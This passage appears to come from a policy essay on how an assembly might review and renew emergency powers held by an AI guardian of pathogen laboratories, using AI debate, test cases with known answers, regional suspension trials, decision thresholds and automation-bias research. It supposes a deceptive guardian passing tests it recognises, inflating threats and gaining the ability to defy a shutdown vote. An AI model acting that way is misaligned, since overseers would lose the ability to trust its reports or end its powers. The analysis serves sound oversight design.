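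Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people across five arrangements. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half started with a mistaken general belief about it. In the debate condition, they read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each making three arguments of up to 100 words, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not really change among people who dealt with a single AI consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

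The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Grouping judges and weighting their votes by confidence did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues calculated this from judgements they had already collected. When groups of people discussed the debate before giving a final answer, their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before, 62.2% after). These discussions lasted only three to ten minutes among a handful of strangers, so the result is weak evidence against giving an assembly time to deliberate.

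These figures would give only limited support for renewal. If a weighted vote is right 65.3% of the time, whichever answer is true, its verdict that the emergency persists would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and would raise the members' probability from 30% to 45%. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, which would raise the probability from 30% to 56%, but only about 28% of the judgements were that confident.

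An assembly could let a weaker, trusted AI judge the debates instead, but debate may not help every AI judge. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain that fall. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern.

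Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one AI propose answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, a second criticise them, and a weaker AI judge whether they were right. In three of five pairings, the judge's verdicts were 7 to 16 points better when it heard the critic as well as the proposer, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the judge treated the critic's disagreement as an opinion to summarise. Because they tested only five pairings, they present this explanation as a hypothesis.

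Their other findings apply fairly well to a guardian AI. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points, and barely affected how often they rejected right ones. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent written critique might serve an assembly as well as a long debate. The critique should make claims that a member's aide can check, for example that a laboratory bought its equipment a year before the guardian says the plot began.

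But the judges in this experiment could see the whole problem, while assembly members would see only what the debaters chose to show them. An opponent limited to the guardian's files would also share the weakness of agencies that read only its feed. The size of the ability gap matters too. In 2025 Engels and colleagues tested several methods of oversight in four games. Debate did best, according to Elasky and colleagues, but every method succeeded less often as the system under scrutiny grew stronger. A guardian much more capable than people would be well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested debate.

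### Cases with known answers

Experimenters can measure a judge's accuracy because they already know the answers. The assembly's reviewer could do the same by mixing cases whose answers it knows into the guardian's workload. Some would be laboratories that human inspectors had recently searched and found harmless, including a few with careless paperwork, and others would be staged attempts. The reviewer would seal the answers beforehand so nobody could choose afterwards which cases to count.

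Even a small error rate matters because the guardian inspects so many laboratories. Suppose it inspects 400 and mislabels 1% of the harmless ones as attempts to make a pathogen. In a year when nobody was making one, it would report about four attempts and have a 98% chance of reporting at least one. An error rate of 2.75% would be enough to produce all eleven attempts in its report.

A reviewer could detect an error rate that high with a few hundred test cases. If the guardian labelled 200 harmless cases without a mistake, its error rate would probably be below 1.5%, because a guardian with a 1.5% error rate would label all 200 correctly only about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would produce six false attempts a year on average, and eleven or more in only about 4% of years with no real attempts. A perfect score would therefore make it unlikely that honest mistakes explained the whole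 report, though some of the eleven could still be mistakes.

Testing the guardian on sample cases assumes that it handles real cases the same way. The easiest cases to write are plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, but an alarmist guardian goes wrong on the doubtful ones. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because a computer could check the answers, and they say their results have yet to be tested in less clear-cut fields. Reviewers should therefore take many of their cases from old investigations that were difficult at the time and that inspectors have since resolved.

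A capable system may also recognise that it is taking a test. Suppose the members think there is a 20% chance that the guardian is deceptive, and that a deceptive guardian would recognise the test and behave well 80% of the time, while an honest one would always pass. A pass would then lower the estimated chance of deception only from 20% to 17%. If a deceptive guardian recognised the test 10% of the time, a pass would lower it to 2%. Nobody would know the real recognition rate, and it is safer to assume a high one when the system is more capable than its examiners. A failure would be informative whatever the rate, because a guardian has no obvious reason to fail a test on purpose.

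Real cases are also better than invented ones because a laboratory that inspectors have already searched contains nothing artificial for the guardian to notice. The number of such cases depends on how many laboratories the inspectors still visit, so cutting their budget would also weaken the test. Known-answer cases are probably best at finding an alarmist guardian, which doesn't try to hide its mistakes. A good score should do little to reassure an assembly whose main worry is that the guardian invents attempts.

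### Suspending part of the guardian's powers

In the Belmarsh case, the courts could roughly compare Britain with other countries. Of the 45 countries in the Council of Europe, only Britain had suspended the right to liberty. A committee of senior politicians found this puzzling because France, Italy and Germany had also faced terrorist threats. The Attorney General replied that Britain was in greater danger as a prominent enemy of Al-Qaeda and an ally of the United States. The comparison could not settle the matter because the countries differed in other ways.

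The assembly could arrange a better comparison by letting the guardian's power to halt work lapse in one region, chosen by lot, and putting human inspectors there in its place. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly recommend testing advice on which research project to fund by also funding a randomly chosen one. Without the lottery, the assembly would probably pick the safest region and learn only that it was safe.

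The trial works because, while the guardian is stopping nearly every attack, a quiet year gives little evidence about whether the emergency has ended. If nobody guarded the laboratories and the chance of an attempt in each emergency year were still 50%, a quiet year would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lower the probability that the emergency persists to 18%. But the trial would also carry a 15% chance of an outbreak, which is far too high when the outbreak could become a pandemic.

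Human inspectors change this trade-off because the assembly can see both the attempts they stop and the attempts they miss. A year with no attempts is therefore as informative as it would be without any protection, although the inspectors prevent most of the harm. The table assumes that inspectors stop 80% of attempts and the guardian stops 98%, that there is at most one attempt a year, and that the trial region contains a fifth of the danger. It leaves out the guardian's own reports of attempts.

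| Arrangement for one year | Chance of an outbreak | Probability that the emergency persists, after a year with no outbreak and no attempt found by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian keeps all its powers | 0.3% | 30% |
| Inspectors replace it in one region | 0.8% | 28% |
| Inspectors replace it everywhere | 3% | 18% |
| Nobody replaces it | 15% | 18% |

A trial in one region is fairly safe, but the assembly would learn from it slowly. It would take a dozen or so quiet years to bring the probability that the emergency persists below 10%, compared with two years if inspectors replaced the guardian everywhere. The regional trial would be more useful if the danger were still there, because inspectors who caught an attempt would prove that the emergency persisted, using evidence the guardian had not handled. The guardian's supporters therefore have a reason to want the trial too.

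The results depend on the 50% figure, which may come partly from the guardian. If the real chance of an attempt were 10% a year, a quiet year with inspectors everywhere would lower the probability only from 30% to 28%. A group that needs three years to make a pathogen would also make no attempt in the first year. Plotters who heard about the trial might move to the region, making the danger there worse than it would be after a full lapse.

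The assembly can reduce the risk of a trial by choosing which power to suspend. A pandemic would cross a region's border, so a failed regional trial would expose many people who had no say in it. The assembly could instead suspend only the guardian's power to halt laboratory work on its own authority, while still letting it inspect every laboratory. A human inspector would then have to confirm each halt within, say, a day. If the inspectors examined the laboratories and confirmed nine of eleven requests, the result would support the guardian's account, while confirming only two would count heavily against it. This trial exposes people only to the danger of a day's delay. But it tests the guardian's reports, not the level of danger, and it works only if the inspectors resist automation bias.

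The suspension must also cover the guardian's standing orders in the region, or the assembly would learn as little from the trial as Congress learned from the lapse of Section 702. Inspectors should report the results, because the guardian has a stake in them. Before the trial begins, the assembly should decide what would restore the power at once, such as one confirmed attempt. Otherwise, members who fear blame might end the trial at the first rumour, and members who dislike the guardian might continue it after a real warning.

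## Deciding whether to renew

Inspections, test cases and trials give the assembly a probability that the emergency persists, and by the expiry date it has to decide whether that probability is high enough to renew the powers. A 6% probability is enough if a lapse during a real emergency would be a hundred times as bad as a needless renewal, but not if it would be only ten times as bad.

### The renewal threshold

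The assembly can make two mistakes. If it renews the powers after the emergency has ended, the public bears a cost *C* in closed laboratories, delayed vaccines and authority handed to a machine for no purpose. If it lets the powers lapse while the emergency persists, the public bears a cost *L*, mostly the deaths that the guardian would have prevented. With *p* as the probability that the emergency persists, the expected cost of renewing is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of a lapse is *p* × *L*. Renewal does less expected harm when *p* × *L* is the larger of the two, which is the same as

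*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the renewal threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two mistakes, so members can measure harm in any unit. A threshold of 50% means the two mistakes are equally bad. Members who vote out of fear of blame follow the same formula, with blame to themselves in place of harm to the public.

Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *C*, the harm from a year of unnecessary inspections and closures, is 10. The threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%, so the assembly would renew even after its inspectors contradicted the guardian and lowered the probability to 5.6%. But a needless renewal may also make the powers harder to end. If members see a 3% chance that one more needless year would make the powers permanent, and think permanent powers three times as bad as a mistaken lapse, they should add 3% of 3,000, or 90, to *C*. The threshold then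 rises to 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The assembly should now let the powers lapse at 5.6%, but still renew them at 32%, the probability based on the guardian's report alone.

| *C* (with *L* = 1,000) | Threshold | Expected costs at 5.6% | Expected costs at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | Renewing 9, lapse 56: renew | Renewing 7, lapse 320: renew |
| 100 | 9.1% | Renewing 94, lapse 56: let lapse | Renewing 68, lapse 320: renew |

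Members don't have to agree on an exact figure for *C*. At a probability of 5.6%, the decision changes when *C* passes 59, so they only need to judge whether a needless renewal is more or less than a seventeenth as bad as a mistaken lapse. They should debate this before the year's evidence arrives, because a member who already knows the probability can choose a value of *C* that produces the vote she wants.

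The formula includes the risk of permanence only when renewal is unnecessary, but the powers could also become permanent after a justified renewal. If members count the 90 for that risk whether or not the emergency persists, the threshold rises from 9.1% to 9.9%.

### When the stakes settle the vote in advance

With a threshold of 1%, the review is close to a formality even when the evidence is good. Given the error rates assumed earlier for the guardian and the inspectors, the probability that the emergency continues drops below 1% only when both report that it has ended, which happens in fewer than six years out of a hundred. The assembly would renew in the other 94, needlessly in 64 of them. With a threshold of 9.1%, it would in effect follow the inspectors. It would renew in 41 years, needlessly in 14 of them, and would wrongly let the powers lapse in three.

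If the harm from a needless renewal really is only 10, renewing nearly every year is the right policy and involves no deception. So a reviewer who finds that the vote never changes should ask where the figure for *C* came from before accusing the members of carelessness.

The problem grows with the stakes. If *L* is a million and *C* is 100, the threshold is 0.01%. If the guardian then reports that the emergency persists, the assembly could let the powers lapse only after at least five teams of inspectors, whose mistakes were unrelated, all reported that it had ended, and no assembly will pay for five teams. A member could conclude that a danger large enough to threaten civilisation justifies permanent powers on almost any evidence.

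That conclusion depends on counting the largest harms on one side only. Some people who worry about pandemics also worry that an AI with permanent powers could do irreversible damage. Suppose members think permanent rule by the guardian would be as bad as a catastrophic pandemic, and let *H* be the harm of either. If a lapse during a real emergency adds nine percentage points to the chance of a pandemic, and a needless renewal adds one point to the chance of permanent rule, then *L* is 0.09*H* and *C* is 0.01*H*. The threshold is 10% however large *H* is. Members may reasonably think one harm worse than the other, but then they have to argue about how bad permanent rule would be, and can't settle the question by citing the size of a pandemic alone.

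*L* also depends on who takes over from the guardian. Under the figures used for the suspension trials, the chance of an outbreak in an emergency year is 50% if nobody guards the laboratories, 10% if human inspectors do, and 1% if the guardian does. A lapse therefore adds 49 percentage points of risk without inspectors and nine with them. If *L* is 1,000 without inspectors, it is about 184 with them, and the threshold rises to 5.2% when *C* is 10 and to 35% when *C* is 100. With inspectors and a *C* of 100, the assembly would let the powers lapse even at a probability of 32%. An assembly that has kept its inspectors in practice can reach a different decision on the same evidence than one that has dismissed them, and dismissing them may make renewal unavoidable.

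The guardian should not supply the cost estimates either, because it could use them to win renewal without changing the evidence of danger. At a probability of 5.6% and with *C* at 100, it would only have to persuade members that a lapse would cost more than 1,700 instead of 1,000. It could also understate *C*, though some of that cost can be counted, such as how many of the laboratories it closed turned out to be harmless and how long their work stopped.

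The chance of permanence is much harder to estimate, because nobody has data on AI systems with powers like these. Rost describes three ways a more capable authority's mandate tends to grow. Legislatures may give the authority more tasks because it did the first one well. The authority may exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, or extend its work across boundaries that were never clear. A reviewer could look for signs of this growth by counting the tasks the guardian acquired during the year, checking whether anyone approved them beforehand, and asking human inspectors how long they would need to take over. If the answer was three weeks last year and is five months now, *C* has gone up.

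### Shorter terms and narrower powers

The assembly can also renew for less than a year or renew only some of the powers. A shorter term helps most when better evidence is coming. Suppose the inspectors are late, and members have only the guardian's report and a probability of 32% on the expiry date. With *C* at 100 and *L* at 1,000, the expected harm is 68 for a full year's renewal and 320 for a lapse. If the assembly renews for three months and then follows the inspectors, the expected harm is about 51, provided both kinds of harm build up evenly over the year.

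The benefit of a short renewal comes from the inspectors' report. Three more months followed by another opinion from the same guardian would only repeat the vote. Congress similarly gained little from the six-week extension of Section 702 in April 2026, because the administration did not publish the court's ruling before the next debate. A short renewal is also a poor choice if the risk of permanence comes from each vote to renew rather than from the passing of time, because two short renewals would then carry that risk twice.

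Narrowing the powers means taking away whichever one does the most harm if the emergency is over. The assembly might require a human inspector to confirm every halt, extending the rule suggested for a trial to the whole term. The table's figures for this option are invented, on the assumption that a guardian limited in this way would be easier to do without but would sometimes stop a plot too late.

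| Choice | Cost if the emergency has ended | Cost if it persists | Expected cost at 5.6% | Expected cost at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew all powers | 100 | 0 | 94 | 68 |
| Renew, with human confirmation of halts | 30 | 100 | 34 | 52 |
| Let the powers lapse | 0 | 1,000 | 56 | 320 |

On these figures the narrower mandate is the best choice at any probability between about 3% and 41%, which covers most of the results a reviewer is likely to report. This is partly because 30 is a low figure for the loss from keeping the narrower mandate after the emergency has ended. A guardian that keeps its sensors may be nearly as hard to remove as one that can close laboratories. If the loss is 60, the narrower mandate is the best choice only between 6% and 29%, so the powers should lapse at 5.6% and the assembly should renew all of them at 32%.

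The table omits one advantage of letting the powers lapse. The assembly can grant them again if new evidence of danger appears in the spring, but if it renews them now, it may be unable to take them back from a guardian that has become indispensable. An outbreak during the lapse would be just as irreversible, so this advantage is largest where inspectors are likely to notice trouble early.

### Deferring to a guardian that knows more

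Members might prefer to skip the arithmetic and do what the guardian recommends. A guardian with the right goals would want what they want and know much more than they do about pathogens and the people who might make them. Philosophers have a formal version of this idea for human experts, the track-record argument, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends to machines. It holds that if an adviser is reliably right more often than you are, you should adopt its judgement outright, since any compromise with your own risks making you less accurate. A member who judges 70% of laboratories correctly does best by always agreeing with a guardian that judges 95% correctly.

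Lange calls this position "AI Preemptionism", because the machine's verdict replaces the user's own reasons, and he rejects it. An AI with an excellent record can still lack a fact that the user has, and its record makes users likely to assume that it has accounted for that fact. AI systems also shape what their users see, and they show no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert anyone to a mistake. A user who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict has no reasons left that could show her it is wrong.

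He proposes instead that an AI's output should count as one reason among others, though often a heavy one. This matters when several sources disagree with the guardian. Suppose the odds about one laboratory start out even, and four inspectors, each right 70% of the time and making unrelated mistakes, all contradict a guardian that is right 95% of the time. The probability that the inspectors are right is 61%. With three inspectors it would be 40%, and the member should side with the guardian. A member who lets the guardian's verdict replace all other evidence ignores the inspectors in both cases.

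Under Lange's rule the user defers strongly by default but withholds or reconsiders that deference in any of four situations:

- the question falls outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system has plausibly not considered.

The guardian faces the first of these because its scored forecasts cover suspects and laboratories but not whether the emergency as a whole persists. A guardian that wants to keep its powers also has a conflict of interest as direct as any minister's. This removes one of the usual advantages of machine advice, since Lange mentions that an AI may have fewer conflicts than a human expert because it works without social or economic pressure. He expected few AI systems of 2025 to qualify for default deference. The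 closest were narrow ones, such as medical imaging tools that had been through rigorous clinical trials and whose users could question odd results.

A defender of full deference could fairly reply that Lange concedes most of the argument, since the user does what the AI recommends when none of his four conditions applies, as the preemptionist would. How useful his rule is to an assembly therefore depends on whether members can tell when a condition applies. A legislature with its own inspectors can notice that a reliable source disagrees, but one that reads only the guardian's reports will conclude every year that no condition has been met.

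### Checks that depend on the same ability

Rost argues that people governed by a far more capable AI would lose this ability. On one influential view, a government's authority is legitimate only if citizens can follow the reasons for what it does. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody, however kind, has an unchecked capacity to interfere with them, so they must also be able to contest decisions. An AI whose reasoning nobody can follow would therefore undermine legitimacy and freedom as well as accountability.

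If three safeguards each fail in one year out of ten, all three fail together in one year out of a thousand when their causes are unrelated, but in one year out of ten when they fail for the same reason. A mandate that provides for a reviewer, an advocate and a parliamentary debate could therefore be little safer than one with only a reviewer, if all of them depend on the same few people who understand the guardian.

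Rost's conclusion applies to a system that exceeds every human institution across a broad range of subjects, and he offers no evidence that the failures have occurred. In response to the complaint that he rigged the test by judging a superhuman agent against standards written for people, he notes that the same standards produce mixed results for central banks, courts that use risk scores and the European Commission, so not everything fails them.

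Part of Rost's argument doesn't apply to the example mandate, because renewal depends on a narrower question. An inspector who opens a freezer and finds ordinary flu samples doesn't have to follow the guardian's reasoning to know that it was wrong about the freezer. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results, and having several AI systems check one another. Pathogen control fits the first suggestion poorly, since its best results are events that never happen. The inspectors, the suspension trials and the disguised orders for DNA produce results that people can see, but if the assembly stops funding them, Rost's description will fit the mandate.

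His paper also draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone has the right to be in charge because they know more. In a renewal vote, members can sensibly give the guardian's estimate of *p* whatever weight its record deserves without deferring to it in the same way on *C* and *L*. Those are partly judgements about how much self-government to give up for how much safety, and knowledge of pathogens confers no special authority on that.

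### Needless or useless

Rost's account gives a reason to review even an aligned guardian's report, because the failures he describes remain even when the AI is trying to carry out its mandate. A sceptic might say that an aligned guardian's report is true, so a review wastes time, and that a misaligned guardian will deceive or ignore the reviewers, so a review cannot help. Rost accepts something close to the second point, since he treats questions of governance as moot if nobody has solved alignment for systems that capable.

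The first half of the dilemma confuses good intentions with good judgement. Cincinnatus, the Roman dictator whom Rost mentions, took office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis and resigned within sixteen days. A dictator with the same loyalty but worse judgement might have stayed for the full six months, convinced that the enemy was regrouping. Similarly, the alarmist guardian wants what the assembly wants, but its report is worth only two percentage points. Even if a guardian's judgement were perfect, the members would still need the review, because they could not otherwise know that it was perfect.

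A guardian that starts out accurate can also become less so. Engineers call this model drift, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list it among the ordinary ways AI systems degrade. It can happen even if the guardian itself does not change. Suppose that a laboratory technique is rare and suspicious in the guardian's first year and routine in vaccine research by its fifth. If the guardian's criteria stay the same, it might send false alarms in 40% of the years without an emergency at first and in 90% later. The same report of "persists" would raise the probability of an emergency from 30% to 51% in the early period but only to 32% in the late one. Members who had rightly learned to trust the guardian would have no warning of the change. Gaube and colleagues recommend watching for drift in aggregate results, because single outputs seldom reveal it. The assembly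 should therefore weigh recent scores more heavily than old ones, and should start a new record whenever the makers replace or retrain the guardian.

The second half of the dilemma assumes that an unaligned guardian could defeat any review. Gaube and colleagues distinguish two abilities that human overseers need. To monitor, overseers must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an available action that works. An assembly may have only one of these abilities. It might see a problem because it can read every file, but be unable to act because it has no inspectors to take over. Or it might be able to end the powers at midnight but not know when it should, because it knows only what the guardian reports. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing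 harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

Partial control is still worth having. Suppose that, of a hundred guardians that could all have produced the same record, 60 are aligned and accurate, 25 are honest but biased, 10 are deceptive but depend on people who would obey a vote to end their powers, and 5 could ignore the vote. A good review can improve the decision for the 35 in the middle two groups. It adds some expense and delay for the 60, and is useless only for the last 5. These proportions are invented, but the sceptic's argument holds only if the two middle groups are almost empty, and nobody has shown that they would be.

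The sceptic's argument about time is stronger. A deceptive guardian that cannot ignore a vote this year may be able to later. If it had a 10% chance of gaining that ability in each year of renewed powers, the chance that it had done so after five renewals would be 41%. So a review that protects the assembly in the first year may not protect it in the sixth, which is another reason to increase *C* at each renewal.

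### How people weigh an algorithm's advice

The threshold assumes that members will give the guardian's report its proper weight. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many people do not, though how often they err varies greatly with the task.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images flash past, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A humanlike robot, which had told them it was fallible, then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. When the robot agreed and they kept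 their answer, they became more confident, even though its agreement was random.

Switching was sometimes reasonable, since participants did not know that the advice was random, and those who switched had started out less sure than those who held firm. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to switch. But the experiment resembles a renewal vote in one important way, because nobody told participants whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds, and members of the assembly would seldom find out either.

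People resisted bad advice much better when they could check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, correct or incorrect at random and labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where all the features needed to answer correctly were visible, the cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

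Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but Kahn and colleagues could not prove it, because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI. The cadets also scored higher in the practice rounds (77% against 52%), although practice scores did not predict who would follow bad advice. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they heard that it was still in development, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

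Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. The civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. If legislators behave similarly, a one-hour briefing on how the guardian works could make them trust it more without improving their judgement.

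An excellent record can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This complicates the track-record argument, because the record that justifies trust also makes a late failure harder to catch.

Rejecting a system's correct assessment can be as deadly as trusting a wrong one. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. In 2003 errors by the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn report that the operators' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues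 also report that both of their groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. That figure may overstate the problem, because they counted people as following the advice only if they switched their answers, and some who did not switch may already have agreed with it.

Agreement between people and an AI is therefore a poor measure of whether they rely on it sensibly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires people to be able to tell the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly. An assembly that followed an accurate guardian every year would score well on agreement but might still be unable to recognise the guardian's first wrong report.

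### What reduces over-reliance

The most useful remedy for a renewal vote, and one of the simplest, is to have voters decide before they see the AI's threat assessment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports similar results for design features that make users stop and think, and adds that incentives and easily understood explanations can help.

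Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, but otherwise they can increase it. A guardian's account of patterns in millions of purchases would be persuasive and nearly impossible to check, so it might do members more harm than a bare probability. A list of addresses, dates and serial numbers that an aide could verify in an afternoon would be better than either.

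The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they already had a favourable view of AI. The voting procedure should therefore not make refusal harder than renewal. If members must explain a vote against the guardian in writing but need only press a button to vote for it, the rules will add to the bias.

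More time might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. It also gives a practical measure of the bias, the share of correct human judgements that people abandon after wrong advice. The reviewer could test the members this way some months before the vote, using old cases with known answers.

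For the vote itself, each member could read the inspectors' report and write down the probability that the emergency is continuing, then read the guardian's report and write down a new probability. The change shows how much weight she gave the guardian's report. A member who moves from 30% to 75% has treated that report as seven times as likely if the emergency is continuing as if it has ended. The reviewer can then ask her whether she believes that, and show her that the guardian's past false alarms support a ratio of 1.1.

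Members who commit to an answer first may cling to it even when the guardian's warning is true. The reviewer should therefore also check whether members who barely changed their minds had any reason to think the guardian unreliable. After the corrections, the assembly can compare the members' median estimate with the threshold it set before the evidence came in. Members could still vote the other way, but they would have to name the number they disagreed with.
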